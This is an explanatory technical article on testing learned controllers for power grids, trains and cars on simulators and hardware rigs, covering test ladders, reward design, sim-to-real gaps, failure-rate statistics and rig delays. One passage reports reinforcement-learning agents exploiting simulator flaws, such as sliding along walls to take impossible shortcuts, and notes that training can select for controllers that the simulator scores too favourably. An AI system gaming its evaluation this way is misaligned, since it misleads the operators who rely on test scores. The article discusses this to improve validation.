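# Testing AI controllers for power grids, railways and road vehicles on simulators and hardware rigs

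## What a surrogate test is and why learned controllers need one

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and sends commands to it. Engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is an electricity network, a train on its line or a car in traffic. Grid operators, railways and carmakers cannot safely try an unproven controller on a live plant, so they first test it on a surrogate, which is anything that takes the plant's place during a test. A surrogate can be a computer model, laboratory hardware, a scaled-down copy or a closed track. Unlike a conventional controller, which follows explicit rules that an engineer wrote, a learned controller gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. This makes the surrogate both more necessary and harder to trust.

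On a sunny day, a solar plant near the end of a rural power line raises the voltage there, sometimes past the permitted limit. The plant's inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into alternating current, can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power or raise it by injecting reactive power. Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth each cycle without delivering any net energy.

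The two jobs share the inverter's limited capacity. If its rating is S, real power P and reactive power Q must satisfy P² + Q² ≤ S², as *Coordination of PV Smart Inverters Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out. An inverter rated at 100 kVA and delivering 80 kW can absorb up to 60 kvar of reactive power. At 95 kW it can absorb only about 31 kvar, unless the plant reduces its solar output. The controller's only task is to choose Q from moment to moment so that the voltage stays steady.

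Each choice of Q changes the voltage that the controller measures next, forming a closed loop. In an open-loop test, the tester instead feeds the device a fixed series of voltages and checks its responses. Karagiannopoulos, Vasilakis and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Verification of Self-Adapting Data-Driven Controllers in Active Distribution Grids*, point out that the compliance tests in standards and grid codes are typically open loop and can miss many problems. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies gives an example in *Grid Simulation and Power Hardware-in-the-Loop*. Its researchers connected several solar inverters, all with conventional voltage control, to a simulated feeder. With extreme settings (very steep response curves, fast reactions, long delays), the inverters could interact with one another and with the grid. Testing one inverter against a fixed series of voltages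 cannot reveal these interactions.

### Why the test cannot start on the live network

The obvious reason is that other customers share the line, so the errors a controller makes while learning by trial and error would affect their supply. Such a controller also needs many trials. In *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2022), a team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) trained a voltage controller much like the one in the example. Training took 20,000 half-second steps, or nearly three hours, and the controller was still improving at the end.

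A less obvious reason is that engineers at a plant cannot stage a serious disturbance on the live grid. Power Magazine's *How HIL Testing Supports Grid Reliability and Power Project Success*, by staff of the controls vendor Merit Controls, explains that many generators and loads together set the voltage and frequency at the plant's terminals. Engineers can fake a disturbance by adding an offset to the controller's meter readings, but the inverters still receive a normal supply, so the test misses how controller and inverters behave together during a real fault. Merit Controls has an interest in selling HIL testing, but the argument holds regardless.

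### From a model to the live network

Developers usually run a series of tests in which real parts gradually replace modelled ones. The table shows this series for the solar plant.

| Test | What is real | What is modelled | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Nothing; the control method is a script inside the simulation | Controller, inverter, grid, weather | Whether the method works at all, across thousands of cheap scenarios |
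| Software-in-the-loop | The controller's actual code, on an ordinary computer | Inverter, grid, weather, the device that will later run the code | Coding mistakes, wrong signs or units, badly handled messages |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | The controller device, with its code and its ports | Inverter, grid and weather, simulated in real time | Missed deadlines; effects of noise and lost messages |
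| Power hardware-in-the-loop (PHIL) | The inverter as well, with real power flowing through an amplifier | The grid beyond the inverter's terminals; usually the sunshine | How the power equipment responds, as opposed to its model |
| Scaled or closed physical site | All equipment on the site | The wider network and its other users; full size, if the site is scaled | Equipment quirks that nobody thought to model |
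| Shadow mode | The live grid, its measurements and the controller | Nothing, but the controller's decisions have no effect | What real inputs look like; where the controller and the one in charge disagree |
| Limited live use | Everything, within tight limits and with a fallback | Nothing | Actual performance, in whatever conditions happen to occur |

Karagiannopoulos and colleagues number a similar series of levels from 0 (pure simulation) to 4 (the field), but leave out the closed site and shadow mode. Developers use the early levels to catch most flaws because they are cheaper and more flexible than the later ones. The paper's software-in-the-loop level runs the grid and the control as separate programs that exchange signals over a communication link, a slightly different emphasis from the table's. The researchers write that HIL can check the controller's functions thoroughly but cannot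 guarantee how the whole power device will perform.

A higher-level test does not always cover everything a lower-level one does. In the DLR experiment, *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment*, real power flowed through two 30 kVA amplifiers, one imitating the grid and the other standing in for the solar inverter. The learned controller ran as a Python program that exchanged data with the rig over a network link. The rig therefore included neither a commercial inverter nor the device that would eventually house the controller. Karagiannopoulos and colleagues did use a commercial solar inverter, but they calculated its reactive power externally and sent it the result. Both tests can fairly be called PHIL, but neither would reveal that a controller chip was too slow for its job, which the supposedly lower-level HIL test would. *IEEE 2004-2025* (Adewole, Alam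 and colleagues, 2025) now sets out recommended practice for HIL testing of power equipment, including how to build HIL and PHIL rigs and assess their stability and accuracy.

Testing at a physical site is worth the expense because it reveals small differences from simulation. *HomeLabGym* (2024) describes a home-energy controller that was trained in simulation and then run for four days in a real test house. Its reward, the score it had learned to maximise, was only 2% lower than in simulation, though the trial was short. Charging power often fell short of the 1 kW setpoint, and the heat pump adjusted in steps as the room neared its target temperature.

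In shadow mode, the new controller receives real measurements, but they reflect what some other controller did. Because the loop is open, the record will not contain a voltage oscillation that the new controller would have caused. In this respect shadow mode is among the weakest tests, although it looks like the most realistic one short of going live. The closest documented arrangement for grids is in *OptiQU* (Hammermeister, Tönges and colleagues, 2026), which plans to coordinate reactive power across German distribution grids. Its platform lets pilot software run alongside real grid operation without interfering with the existing control systems. The software is a conventional optimiser, not a learned controller, and the paper has no results yet. It plans simulation, then PHIL, then field tests with two grid operators. A learned controller could run on the platform too, since nothing in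 the design seems to depend on how the pilot software got its rules.

### Co-simulation and digital twins

A single simulator rarely covers everything a test needs. The feeder's electrical behaviour, the communication network and the passing clouds may each have their own specialised simulator. Co-simulation runs several simulators together and exchanges values between them at set times. *An Empirical Survey on Co-simulation* (Schweiger, Gomes and colleagues, 2019) describes a coordinating program that gives each simulator its inputs, tells it to advance by one interval, collects the outputs and passes them on. The program can run the simulators one after another, each with the newest values, or all in parallel. Either way, during an interval each simulator has to work from an approximation of what the others are doing.

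The parts of a real plant influence one another continuously. Co-simulation only approximates this, which introduces an error that is not in any of the individual models. Schweiger and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether co-simulation results can be trusted, even when every component is sound. A closed-loop voltage test is a difficult case because the quantity that matters most is the one the simulators exchange.

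A digital twin is a simulation that stays up to date with data from the particular system it represents, such as one feeder with the cables and solar plants it has today. Many definitions require more. In the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), information must also flow from the model back to the physical system and inform decisions about it. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, use an existing three-way distinction. People update a digital model by hand; a digital shadow takes in data continuously but has no guaranteed automatic control; a full digital twin also controls the system. They add that many products sold as twins are shadows. The useful property for testing is the updating, which a shadow also has. A twin that sends commands to the grid is itself a controller and needs to be tested too.

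### What changes when the controller is learned

Verification means checking whether a controller meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking whether it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Certification is a formal decision, by a body with the authority to make it, that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. Simulators need checking too. For them, the National Academies use "verification" to mean checking whether the code solves its equations correctly, and "validation" to mean checking how accurately the model represents the real world, given its intended use.

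Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, the agent adjusts its policy, the mapping from states to actions, to collect more reward. In *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment*, the state was the measured voltage in a few forms, including its distance from nominal and its rate of change. The action was a reactive power setpoint. One part of the reward depended on how far the voltage was from nominal. The other grew with each consecutive step that the voltage stayed within 0.5% of nominal, and reset to zero when it left that range.

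That reward is also the closest thing the controller has to a specification. A conventional inverter follows a written curve that assigns a reactive power to each voltage, so a tester can apply 104% of nominal voltage, look up the required reactive power and compare it with the inverter's output. The reward doesn't specify the correct output for each voltage, how hard the controller may work the equipment or what it should do if a sensor fails. Testers therefore have little to verify the controller against and have to judge it by its effect on the plant. The DLR team did this by mapping which combinations of real and reactive power keep the voltage inside the band, then plotting the agents' choices on the map. All the choices by the agent in simulation fell within the limits, but some by the agent on the hardware fell outside, mostly when real power was low.

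Some learned controllers are less opaque. Karagiannopoulos and colleagues computed ideal inverter settings for many situations and fitted a simple curve to them for each plant, constrained so that reactive power could never rise as voltage rose. Each curve can be read off a graph. Neural networks are the hardest to interpret because their rules consist of a great many numerical weights.

Even the readable curves had trouble outside their training conditions. The researchers had fitted them to 30 summer days on a small simulated network with four solar plants. When they added a fifth plant of only 3 kW, the voltage at the far end of the line went over the limit. To counter this, they wrote a rule by hand that shifts the whole curve so that the inverter absorbs more whenever the average voltage over several minutes is too high. Over a simulated month, the voltage peaked at 105.2% of nominal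 with the old curves and this rule, 105.1% with curves refitted to include the new plant, and 105.4% with the standard grid-code curve, against a limit of 105%.

This failure was mild, and the learned curves still did better than the standard one. But the curves were simple and could only slope one way, which restricted how badly they could go wrong. A neural network has no such restriction unless its designers build one in, and a neighbour installing solar panels is a very ordinary change to a power line. The team considered reinforcement learning for the online correction but chose the simple rule, partly because learning methods came without formal guarantees that they would stay within the limits.

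### Training and testing on the same simulator

The remaining difficulty is that developers often train a learned controller entirely in a simulator and then test it in that same simulator. Controllers that engineers write from first principles have no close equivalent to this problem.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two gaps that are often lumped together as the "sim-to-real gap". The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the difference in how well a particular controller does in each, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J_sim(π) and J_real(π) are the scores of controller π in simulation and in reality. A large reality gap can go with a small performance gap, because a simulator can be wrong in many ways that make no difference to a given controller.

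Training upsets this. Rewrite the simulated score as

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π),

where e(π) is the amount by which the simulator flatters that controller. Training searches for the controller with the highest J_sim. It can get there by finding better control or by finding larger errors in the controller's favour, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes the two. Then the test reports J_sim again. Keeping back some weather data for the test, as a careful developer would, shows whether the controller copes with new weather. It does nothing about e(π), because a model that gets the cables wrong gets them wrong on the held-back days too. Engineers also tune conventional controllers in simulation, so some of this carries over to them, but adjusting a handful of settings gives much less scope for exploiting errors than adjusting thousands of weights.

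*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest demonstration. The team ran nine navigation programs for indoor robots in a real laboratory and in a simulation built from a scan of it. In the simulator, a robot that hit a wall could slide along it, and programs trained by reinforcement learning learned to use this to take shortcuts through space that no real robot could cross. The real robot stopped at the wall. The correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was 0.18, so the simulated ranking was almost useless for predicting the real one. The correlation rose to 0.844 after the team changed some of the simulator's settings, but they chose those settings to maximise it, so the second figure probably overstates somewhat how well the simulator predicts real performance.

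A power-grid version of the sliding wall would be harder to spot. Holding nominal voltage took up to 6.5 kvar of reactive power on the DLR rig, but at most 4.6 kvar in the software model. The team suspected that capacitors in the amplifiers caused the extra demand, in which case a real feeder would not have it. An agent that had learned the software's figures would pass every software test and then supply too little reactive power on the hardware. Whether it would adapt is unknown, because *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* reports one agent trained and tested in software and another trained and tested on hardware, but no test of either agent in the other setting.

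*LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) does test its trained controllers in a new environment, though only by moving them from one simulator to another. The controllers managed motorway on-ramps and a virtual power plant (a group of small energy resources run as one). They trained in a fast, simple simulator and then ran in a more detailed one without further learning. The traffic controller with the best score in the simple simulator lost about 10% of its throughput. The cheapest power-plant controller became about 9% more expensive to run, and the rankings did not fully carry over. A second simulator is an inexpensive and evidently worthwhile check, but it cannot reveal an error that both simulators share.

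Another option is to introduce model error deliberately. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026), the controller uses a grid model with randomly altered line parameters, while the unaltered grid stands in for reality. Training a controller on many altered versions of the plant follows the same reasoning, but it isn't always enough. A vehicle-powertrain controller in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was trained this way and still overshot badly on the physical test system, because what it had learned about backlash, the play between gear teeth, did not transfer. A version that added a conventional model-based controller transferred best.

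Training on a more accurate model helps more directly. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that two stabilising controllers looked successful in simulation, but only the one trained on an accurate model worked in the laboratory without adjustment. The other, trained on a poor approximation, was brittle there.

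## Deciding what the tests must show and how many are needed

Before running any tests, testers write down the controller's operating domain, meaning the conditions under which it should work. They then list the hazards, or ways it could cause harm, derive scenarios from them and set a pass criterion for each scenario. They set the criteria first because a tester who has already seen the voltage peak at 105.3% of nominal can usually find a reason to accept it. Testers need written criteria more for a learned controller than for a conventional one, because the learned controller's reward doesn't specify the correct behaviour.

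### From operating domain to pass criteria

For the solar plant's voltage controller, the operating domain could be one feeder in its normal switching arrangement, with at most six solar plants, a 100 kVA inverter and a voltage reading every half-second. If engineers feed the line from its other end during repairs, the controller is outside its domain and should hand over to a fixed curve. A test plan might look like this, with invented but plausible values:

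| Hazard | Scenario | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Overvoltage at a customer's premises | A cloud clears within ten seconds while a large load nearby switches off | Every customer's voltage is back below 105% of nominal within a minute |
| Inverters working against one another | A sudden voltage step, with steep response curves on the neighbouring inverters | Voltage swings shrink with each cycle |
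| Overloaded inverter | Full sun and low demand | P² + Q² never exceeds S² |
| Acting on bad data | The voltage reading freezes for five minutes | The controller switches to the fixed curve within ten seconds |
| A changed feeder | A new 3 kW solar plant at the end of the line | Same voltage limit as in the top row, without retraining |

Each row covers many cases, since the cloud can clear faster or the load can be larger. Testers vary these quantities but must leave out combinations that no controller could handle. If holding the voltage takes 40 kvar and the inverter has only 31 kvar to spare, any controller that cannot reduce the solar output will fail, so the case tests the size of the inverter rather than the controller.

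*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version of this process for road vehicles. The team tested the open-source driving system Autoware in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test track. The operating domain was US city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather. The team chose 14 driving tasks, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. The gap between the vehicles and their relative speed define a cut-in case. The team took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins, graded cases by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers, and excluded those that required harder braking than any recorded human had managed. It then ran 36 cases three times each. Autoware failed the whole task if it had a collision in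 any run.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tasks. Its planning software is largely conventional code, but the method treats the car as a black box and would work the same way for a learned planner. Some of the passes look odd because the criterion counted only collisions. In 81% of cases, Autoware over-reacted to the vehicle cutting in, but it still passed. A voltage controller could likewise pass the top row of the table while absorbing far too much reactive power and loading the lines unnecessarily.

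It is hard to say how much of the operating domain such a list covers. The 14 tasks correspond to crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021, but this measures coverage by type only. Left-turn crashes, for example, can happen in countless ways, and the team's 99 cases with a left-turning vehicle are a small sample of them. The crash records also mostly describe human drivers, whose mistakes may differ from a machine's.

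*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring volume instead, meaning how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a given vehicle. This requires no data on how often each scenario occurs, but it counts a once-a-decade coincidence as much as a daily event. The paper shows that weighting each scenario by its probability turns this measure into the crash rate. A grid operator who wants to know how often customers will get too high a voltage needs the weighted figure.

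If developers retrain the controller on the scenarios it failed, passing them later shows little about how it will handle others, so testers need to withhold some scenarios from the developers.

### How many hours without a failure

Suppose the controller runs for n hours without failing. Let p be the probability of a failure in any one hour, the same for every hour and independent of the others. The probability of n clean hours is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, and by convention draws the line where a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

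(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives this derivation of the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty campaigns of n tests would finish without a failure. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence, or about 4.7 for 95% confidence if one test fails.

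Safety functions can require very low failure rates. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, works through the levels in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. The strictest level requires less than one failure in 100 million hours. Setting 3/n = 10⁻⁸ gives n = 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years of continuous testing on one unit.

Adding more rigs isn't enough to reach the target. A hundred HIL rigs running all year accumulate 876,000 hours, which supports a claim of about 3.4 failures per million hours, more than 300 times the target rate. The rigs cannot run faster than real time because the real device needs to receive measurements at their normal rate.

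Pure software can run faster. Butler and Finelli of NASA examined this possibility for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If the system handles K inputs per hour and each takes R hours to test, the expected time to the first failure is about RKt/P, where P is the permitted probability of failure over a mission of t hours. For a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second and is tested at normal speed, with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, this comes to 1.14 million years. Faster tests shorten this time in proportion, but they expected little gain because real-time systems usually keep their computers fully busy.

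That objection is weaker for a slow controller on today's computers. The voltage controller makes 7,200 half-second decisions an hour. If one computer could simulate a decision and the feeder's response in a millisecond, a thousand computers would get through 300 million hours in about 25 days. A company could afford that, but all 300 million hours would be on a model of the feeder rather than the real one.

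Even real hours count only under strict conditions. Ladkin lists several, again for conventional software:

- The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in service. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination is absent from the test record but turns up occasionally in service, the record is no guide to the failure rate.
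- The failure rate must stay constant and must not depend on what happened earlier in the run. This is easiest to establish for software that returns to a known state after each use.
- Testers must detect every failure.
- Nothing unnoticed in the surroundings may affect the result. In one assessment, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on GPS at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

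All of these apply to learned controllers, some more strongly. Two consecutive hours of the same cloudless afternoon are nearly the same test, so 1,000 recorded summer hours provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent hours. A controller that keeps learning in service has no constant failure rate for the test to bound. If the last house on the line has no meter, the test won't count an overvoltage there.

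### The driving version

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no fatal crashes. If the cars had fatal crashes at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety before sale by test-driving alone.

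The robotaxi company Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in 2026, roughly ten times the pace of RAND's hypothetical fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. By RAND's method, it would take 161 million miles to detect a 20% improvement in injuries, and larger differences take far fewer miles to detect, so this result is statistically solid. Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths.

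Waymo did these analyses itself, but it used public crash reports that others can check. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million of the miles. The institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

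The mileage has two drawbacks for someone deciding whether to release a new controller. Most of it could be collected only because the cars were already in service. It also combines many software releases, because single releases have too few miles to compare, so the record applies to a new release only to the extent that it behaves like the old ones.

### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

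Most simulated hours are uneventful, so testers learn almost nothing about failures from them. Importance sampling instead draws scenarios from a distribution q(x) in which dangerous ones are more common than in the natural distribution p(x). The tester then weights each failure by p(x)/q(x) so that the estimated failure rate still reflects natural conditions.

Suppose that in one hour out of 10,000, a cloud clears just as a large load switches off. The voltage controller fails in 2% of those hours and never otherwise, so its failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.02, or 2 per million hours. Simulating a million randomly sampled hours would produce about two failures, too few for a useful estimate.

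If the tester now makes half the simulated hours dangerous, about 5,000 of 10,000 runs are dangerous and 100 of those end in failure. Each failure gets the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, which is again 2 per million, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million runs for the same precision.

The saving depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the controller also fails in one ordinary hour per million, perhaps because of a rare sequence of sensor readings, which brings the true rate to about 3 per million. Only 5,000 of the tester's runs are ordinary, so there is a 99.5% chance that this failure never appears. The test then gives an estimate of 2 per million with a misleadingly small error. In the other 0.5% of campaigns, the failure appears with a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to around 200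 per million. The estimates would average out to the true rate over endless campaigns, but a tester who runs only one will probably get a figure that is too low.

As a partial remedy, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes mixing several sampling distributions so that each dangerous region gets some of the runs, but the tester still has to find those regions.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the dangerous cases. Most of the simulated traffic follows patterns from recorded human driving. At selected moments, the network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle will make a hostile move, such as cutting in. Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning failed, so the team trained only on the moments with real risk.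 In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway, crashes occurred in 1.58 of every 10 million episodes with natural traffic and about 3 of every 1,000 with hostile traffic. After the hostile results were weighted to reflect how often such behaviour occurs in natural traffic, the two crash-rate estimates agreed within the precision of the test. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 episodes with hostile traffic and 190 million with natural traffic, roughly 2,100 times as many. The researchers then drove a real car running Autoware on two closed tracks, feeding virtual vehicles to its software. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million. The reported speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times covers both the simulation and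 the track tests.

Feng and colleagues' test also underestimated the car's crash rate when the network learned from traffic that it was itself controlling, as is usual, even though the crash rate rose greatly during training. They had to collect the training data with a separate, fixed policy instead.

Several of the same researchers have since turned the method into a proposed independent test for automated vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a list of driving tasks with a statistical test in continuous traffic, because a list can only contain situations that someone thought of. In about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, around 1,000 times the human rate. Accelerating the test is hardly necessary when crashes are this frequent, but it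 is useful for controllers that are already nearly good enough.

The continuous traffic also exposed a fault that a hand-written list of test cases would probably have missed. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes froze after replanning its path around an entering vehicle, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

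Researchers have also extended importance sampling to randomness inside the controller. Some learned systems choose actions partly at random, so the same situation can end well a million times and then badly. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter an AI model's weights to make a chosen bad outcome more likely, then correct the estimated probability for the change. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, but used general AI agents rather than grid or vehicle controllers. The method would not help test a voltage controller that always gives the same output for the same inputs.

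### What more runs cannot fix

The random error in a simulated failure rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, but adding runs doesn't reduce the difference between the simulator's failure rate and the real one.

In the cloud example, suppose the real inverter responds a little more slowly than the model, so the controller fails in 8% of the dangerous hours instead of 2%. The true rate is then 8 per million. Leaving the rare sensor fault aside, the 10,000 weighted runs give a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.4 per million, and a million runs narrow it to between 1.96 and 2.04. The extra runs make the tester more confident in an estimate that is only a quarter of the true rate.

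The scenario probabilities can be wrong too. If clouds clear at the bad moment twice as often as in the weather data, every weight is half what it should be. When Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, they mean that it matches what their simulated natural traffic would give in the long run, which doesn't show that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous driving are biased in how people behave, how vehicles move and how often situations occur, and uses records of real crashes to guide its own simulations.

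Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against Michigan's records. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the mix of crash types was similar. This supports the model of other drivers. However, the team gave Autoware the true positions of all objects instead of running its perception software, so the test could not reveal perception failures such as missing pedestrians at dusk.

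The rule of three also limits what a simulator can add. If a team runs the controller on the real feeder for 1,000 hours, replays the same hours in simulation, and finds no real failure that the simulator missed, such failures could still occur in up to 3 of every 1,000 hours. A simulated failure rate of one in 100 million does not lower that limit, so on statistics alone the team can claim no more than it could from the 1,000 real hours. Any stronger claim needs engineering reasons to believe that the model gets the relevant physics right, backed by measurements of its error.

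## Connecting a real controller to a simulated plant

Even with a good plant model, the rig introduces some error into a hardware-in-the-loop test. The simulator calculates in time steps, signals take time to travel, and an amplifier may connect the simulated feeder to the real inverter. These effects can make a stable controller look unstable or hide real instability.

### The HIL cycle

On a HIL rig for the solar plant's voltage controller, a real-time simulator runs the feeder model, and cables connect it to the controller's ordinary ports. The simulator repeats one cycle at a fixed interval, the time step:

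1. The simulator solves the model's equations for the voltages and currents at the end of the step.
2. It outputs the voltage at the solar plant, as a small analogue signal or a digital message.
3. The controller measures the signal, calculates how much reactive power the inverter should absorb and sends back a setpoint.
4. The simulator reads the latest setpoint, enters it in the model and waits for the clock to start the next step.

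The controller runs on its own clock, so it doesn't produce a new setpoint in every simulator cycle. The simulator keeps using the old setpoint until a new one arrives. If the time step is 50 microseconds (µs) and the controller acts every half-second, the simulator runs 10,000 cycles per decision.

A HIL simulator has to keep pace with the real controller, so it can't take shorter steps when voltages change quickly, as an ordinary simulation can. An overrun occurs when the simulator doesn't finish its calculations within a step. *The What, Where and Why of Real-Time Simulation*, by Bélanger, Venne and Paquin of the simulator maker Opal-RT, treats a simulation with overruns as erroneous. If every 50 µs step took 60 µs, the controller would in effect be connected to a grid running at 41.7 Hz instead of 50 Hz.

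A single overrun is harder to notice. It delays one measurement, and the controller may react to a disturbance that never happened. Testers need to log overruns and discard the affected runs. Faruque, Strasser and colleagues (2015), in *Real-Time Simulation Technologies for Power Systems Design, Testing, and Analysis*, give two remedies, lengthening the time step and simplifying the model. Both can make the simulated plant less accurate.

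The right time step depends on how quickly the plant changes. As a rule of thumb, Bélanger and colleagues recommend a step below 5% to 10% of the plant's smallest time constant, roughly how long its fastest part takes to respond. Most of the figures below are theirs. The two for train converters come from a 2023 article by Roxana Ionutiu, an engineer at the manufacturer ABB, in the magazine of the simulator maker dSPACE.

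| Simulated plant | Typical time step |
|---|---|
| Vehicles and other mechanical systems | 1–10 ms, or 0.1–0.5 ms where friction matters |
| Grid voltages and currents, with transients up to 2 kHz | 30–50 µs |
| Power supply along an electric railway | Sometimes below 20 µs |
| Converter that drives a train's motors | About 25 µs |
| Converter that powers a train's lighting, heating and air conditioning | Below 5 µs |

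A short step also reduces the rig's delay. A command that arrives just after the simulator has read its inputs waits almost a full step, and the simulator then needs another step to calculate the response. *Need for speed* (Ionutiu, Mastellone and colleagues, 2014) gives the maximum delay on ABB's train-converter rigs as two steps. With 60 µs steps that is 120 µs, which is longer than the 100 µs cycle of the fastest converter controllers the paper describes. The same delay is negligible for a voltage controller that acts twice a second.

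Converters cause another problem because they switch on and off thousands of times a second, usually in the middle of a simulation step. A simulator that reads its inputs once per step treats each switching event as if it happened at the start of the next step. At 10,000 switching cycles a second, a 10 µs step can misplace an event by up to a tenth of a cycle, which produces ripples in the simulated current that the real circuit doesn't have. One remedy is an input card that records the exact time of each event so that the simulator can correct for it. Another is to shorten the steps, to as little as 250 nanoseconds, by running the model on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure for a particular calculation.

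Shorter time steps improve a simulation's accuracy only up to a point. In the dSPACE article, an FPGA simulation with 4 µs steps nearly matched a much slower offline simulation with 0.1 µs steps. Both differed slightly from laboratory measurements because the model treated resistors and coils as ideal components.

### Adding real power

A power hardware-in-the-loop (PHIL) test includes the real inverter as well. The simulator outputs only low-power signals, so an amplifier reproduces the simulated feeder voltage at the inverter's terminals. Sensors measure the resulting current, and the simulator feeds these measurements into the model. Because a solar inverter exports power, the amplifier has to absorb power as well as supply it.

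*Stability Analysis of Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations for Grid Applications* (Resch, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) compares the two common types of amplifier. Linear amplifiers respond quickly but can waste up to a third of the energy. Switching amplifiers are smaller, cheaper and more than 90% efficient, but slower. The measured delay around the whole loop, including the simulator, was about 125 µs with a linear amplifier and 590 µs with a switching one.

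The delay also depends on how the simulator is connected to the amplifier. Ihrens, Möws and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Time Delays for Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Investigations*, describe a laboratory in Hamburg with several kinds of link. Over optical fibre, the communication and the amplifier's input each add about 1 µs. If the simulator sends text commands instead, the amplifier needs about 5 ms to read each one, a quarter of a 50 Hz cycle. That is too slow for sending the voltage waveform itself but fast enough for slower quantities, such as the average size of the voltage. The team considers delays of milliseconds adequate for studying frequency deviations that last seconds.

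Engineers separate delays that belong to the tested equipment from those that the rig adds. If a battery takes 50 ms to receive a command from its controller, that delay will also occur in the field, so the test should include it. A delay between the simulator and the amplifier exists only in the laboratory, so engineers have to allow for it when they design the test.

### Why a stable circuit can become unstable on the rig

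The simplest way to connect the two halves is the ideal transformer method, in which the simulator sends out a voltage and receives the measured current, as described above. Suppose that the simulated feeder is a voltage source V behind a resistance R_sim, and that the real device is a resistance R_hw. On pass n around the loop, the amplifier applies voltage vₙ to the device, which draws the current vₙ/R_hw. The simulator subtracts the voltage that this current would lose in the feeder:

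vₙ₊₁ = V − (R_sim/R_hw) vₙ

The correct voltage v* is the one that stays the same from pass to pass. Setting vₙ₊₁ = vₙ = v* gives

v* = V × R_hw/(R_sim + R_hw),

which is also the voltage that the device would receive in the real circuit. Subtracting v* from both sides of the first equation shows what happens to an error:

vₙ₊₁ − v* = −(R_sim/R_hw)(vₙ − v*)

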